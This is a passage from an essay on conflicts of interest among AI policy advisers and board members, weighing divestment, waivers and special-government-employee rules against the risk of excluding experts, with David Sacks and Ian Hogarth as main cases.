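The number 400 probably makes the conflict look broader than it is, because by 2025 almost any young technology company had some tie to AI. But the White House's test can make a conflict look too small. For someone worth $1 billion, a $10 million stake is only 1 percent of their assets, yet many people would work hard to protect $10 million.

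Recusal was hardly an option for an adviser whose whole job was AI policy. The remaining options were to divest or get a waiver. A waiver makes it lawful for the adviser to keep both the interest and the influence. If the government publishes the waiver, it also discloses the conflict, though often vaguely.

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary category with looser ethics rules. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365, and that private companies can pay them for time they spend working for the government. He was still in post in late 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. He had sold his stake in xAI, a direct competitor, which removed one reason to doubt him. But his remaining investments gave him an interest in playing down the danger, because many start-ups would gain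 from cheap models and light rules.

### Do strict rules keep out the experts?

The main objection to forced sales is that they would exclude the people who know most. Britain chose Hogarth partly for the connections that had created his conflicts. Someone who has spent ten years investing in AI start-ups may own shares in dozens of private companies and have no buyers for them. In the United States, many officials can postpone the tax on shares they must sell to avoid a conflict, but special government employees like Sacks cannot. Strict rules may therefore favour people who are rich enough not to mind the loss.

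Hogarth's case weakens the objection but does not refute it. He accepted stricter terms than Sacks and served for years, but nobody keeps a list of the experts who declined such terms. OpenAI's experience also suggests a drawback. Hoffman was one of three directors who left in 2023, and the six who remained had less experience of running large companies when the crisis came that November.

The usual reply is that a government or a board can hear an expert without letting the expert decide. Investors can testify, answer written questions, or explain a test to a committee and leave before it votes. Hendrycks continued to advise Gray Swan without owning any of it. This seems right for most questions about AI safety, since the public needs information from investors, and they can give it without having a vote.

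Advice can influence a decision as much as a vote. Sacks was formally an adviser, but few people thought his influence was small. A minister who cannot follow a technical argument may adopt the view of whoever explains it. The minister therefore needs a second expert who has different interests and has seen the same evidence. If the model is unreleased, that expert may be hard to find outside the company.
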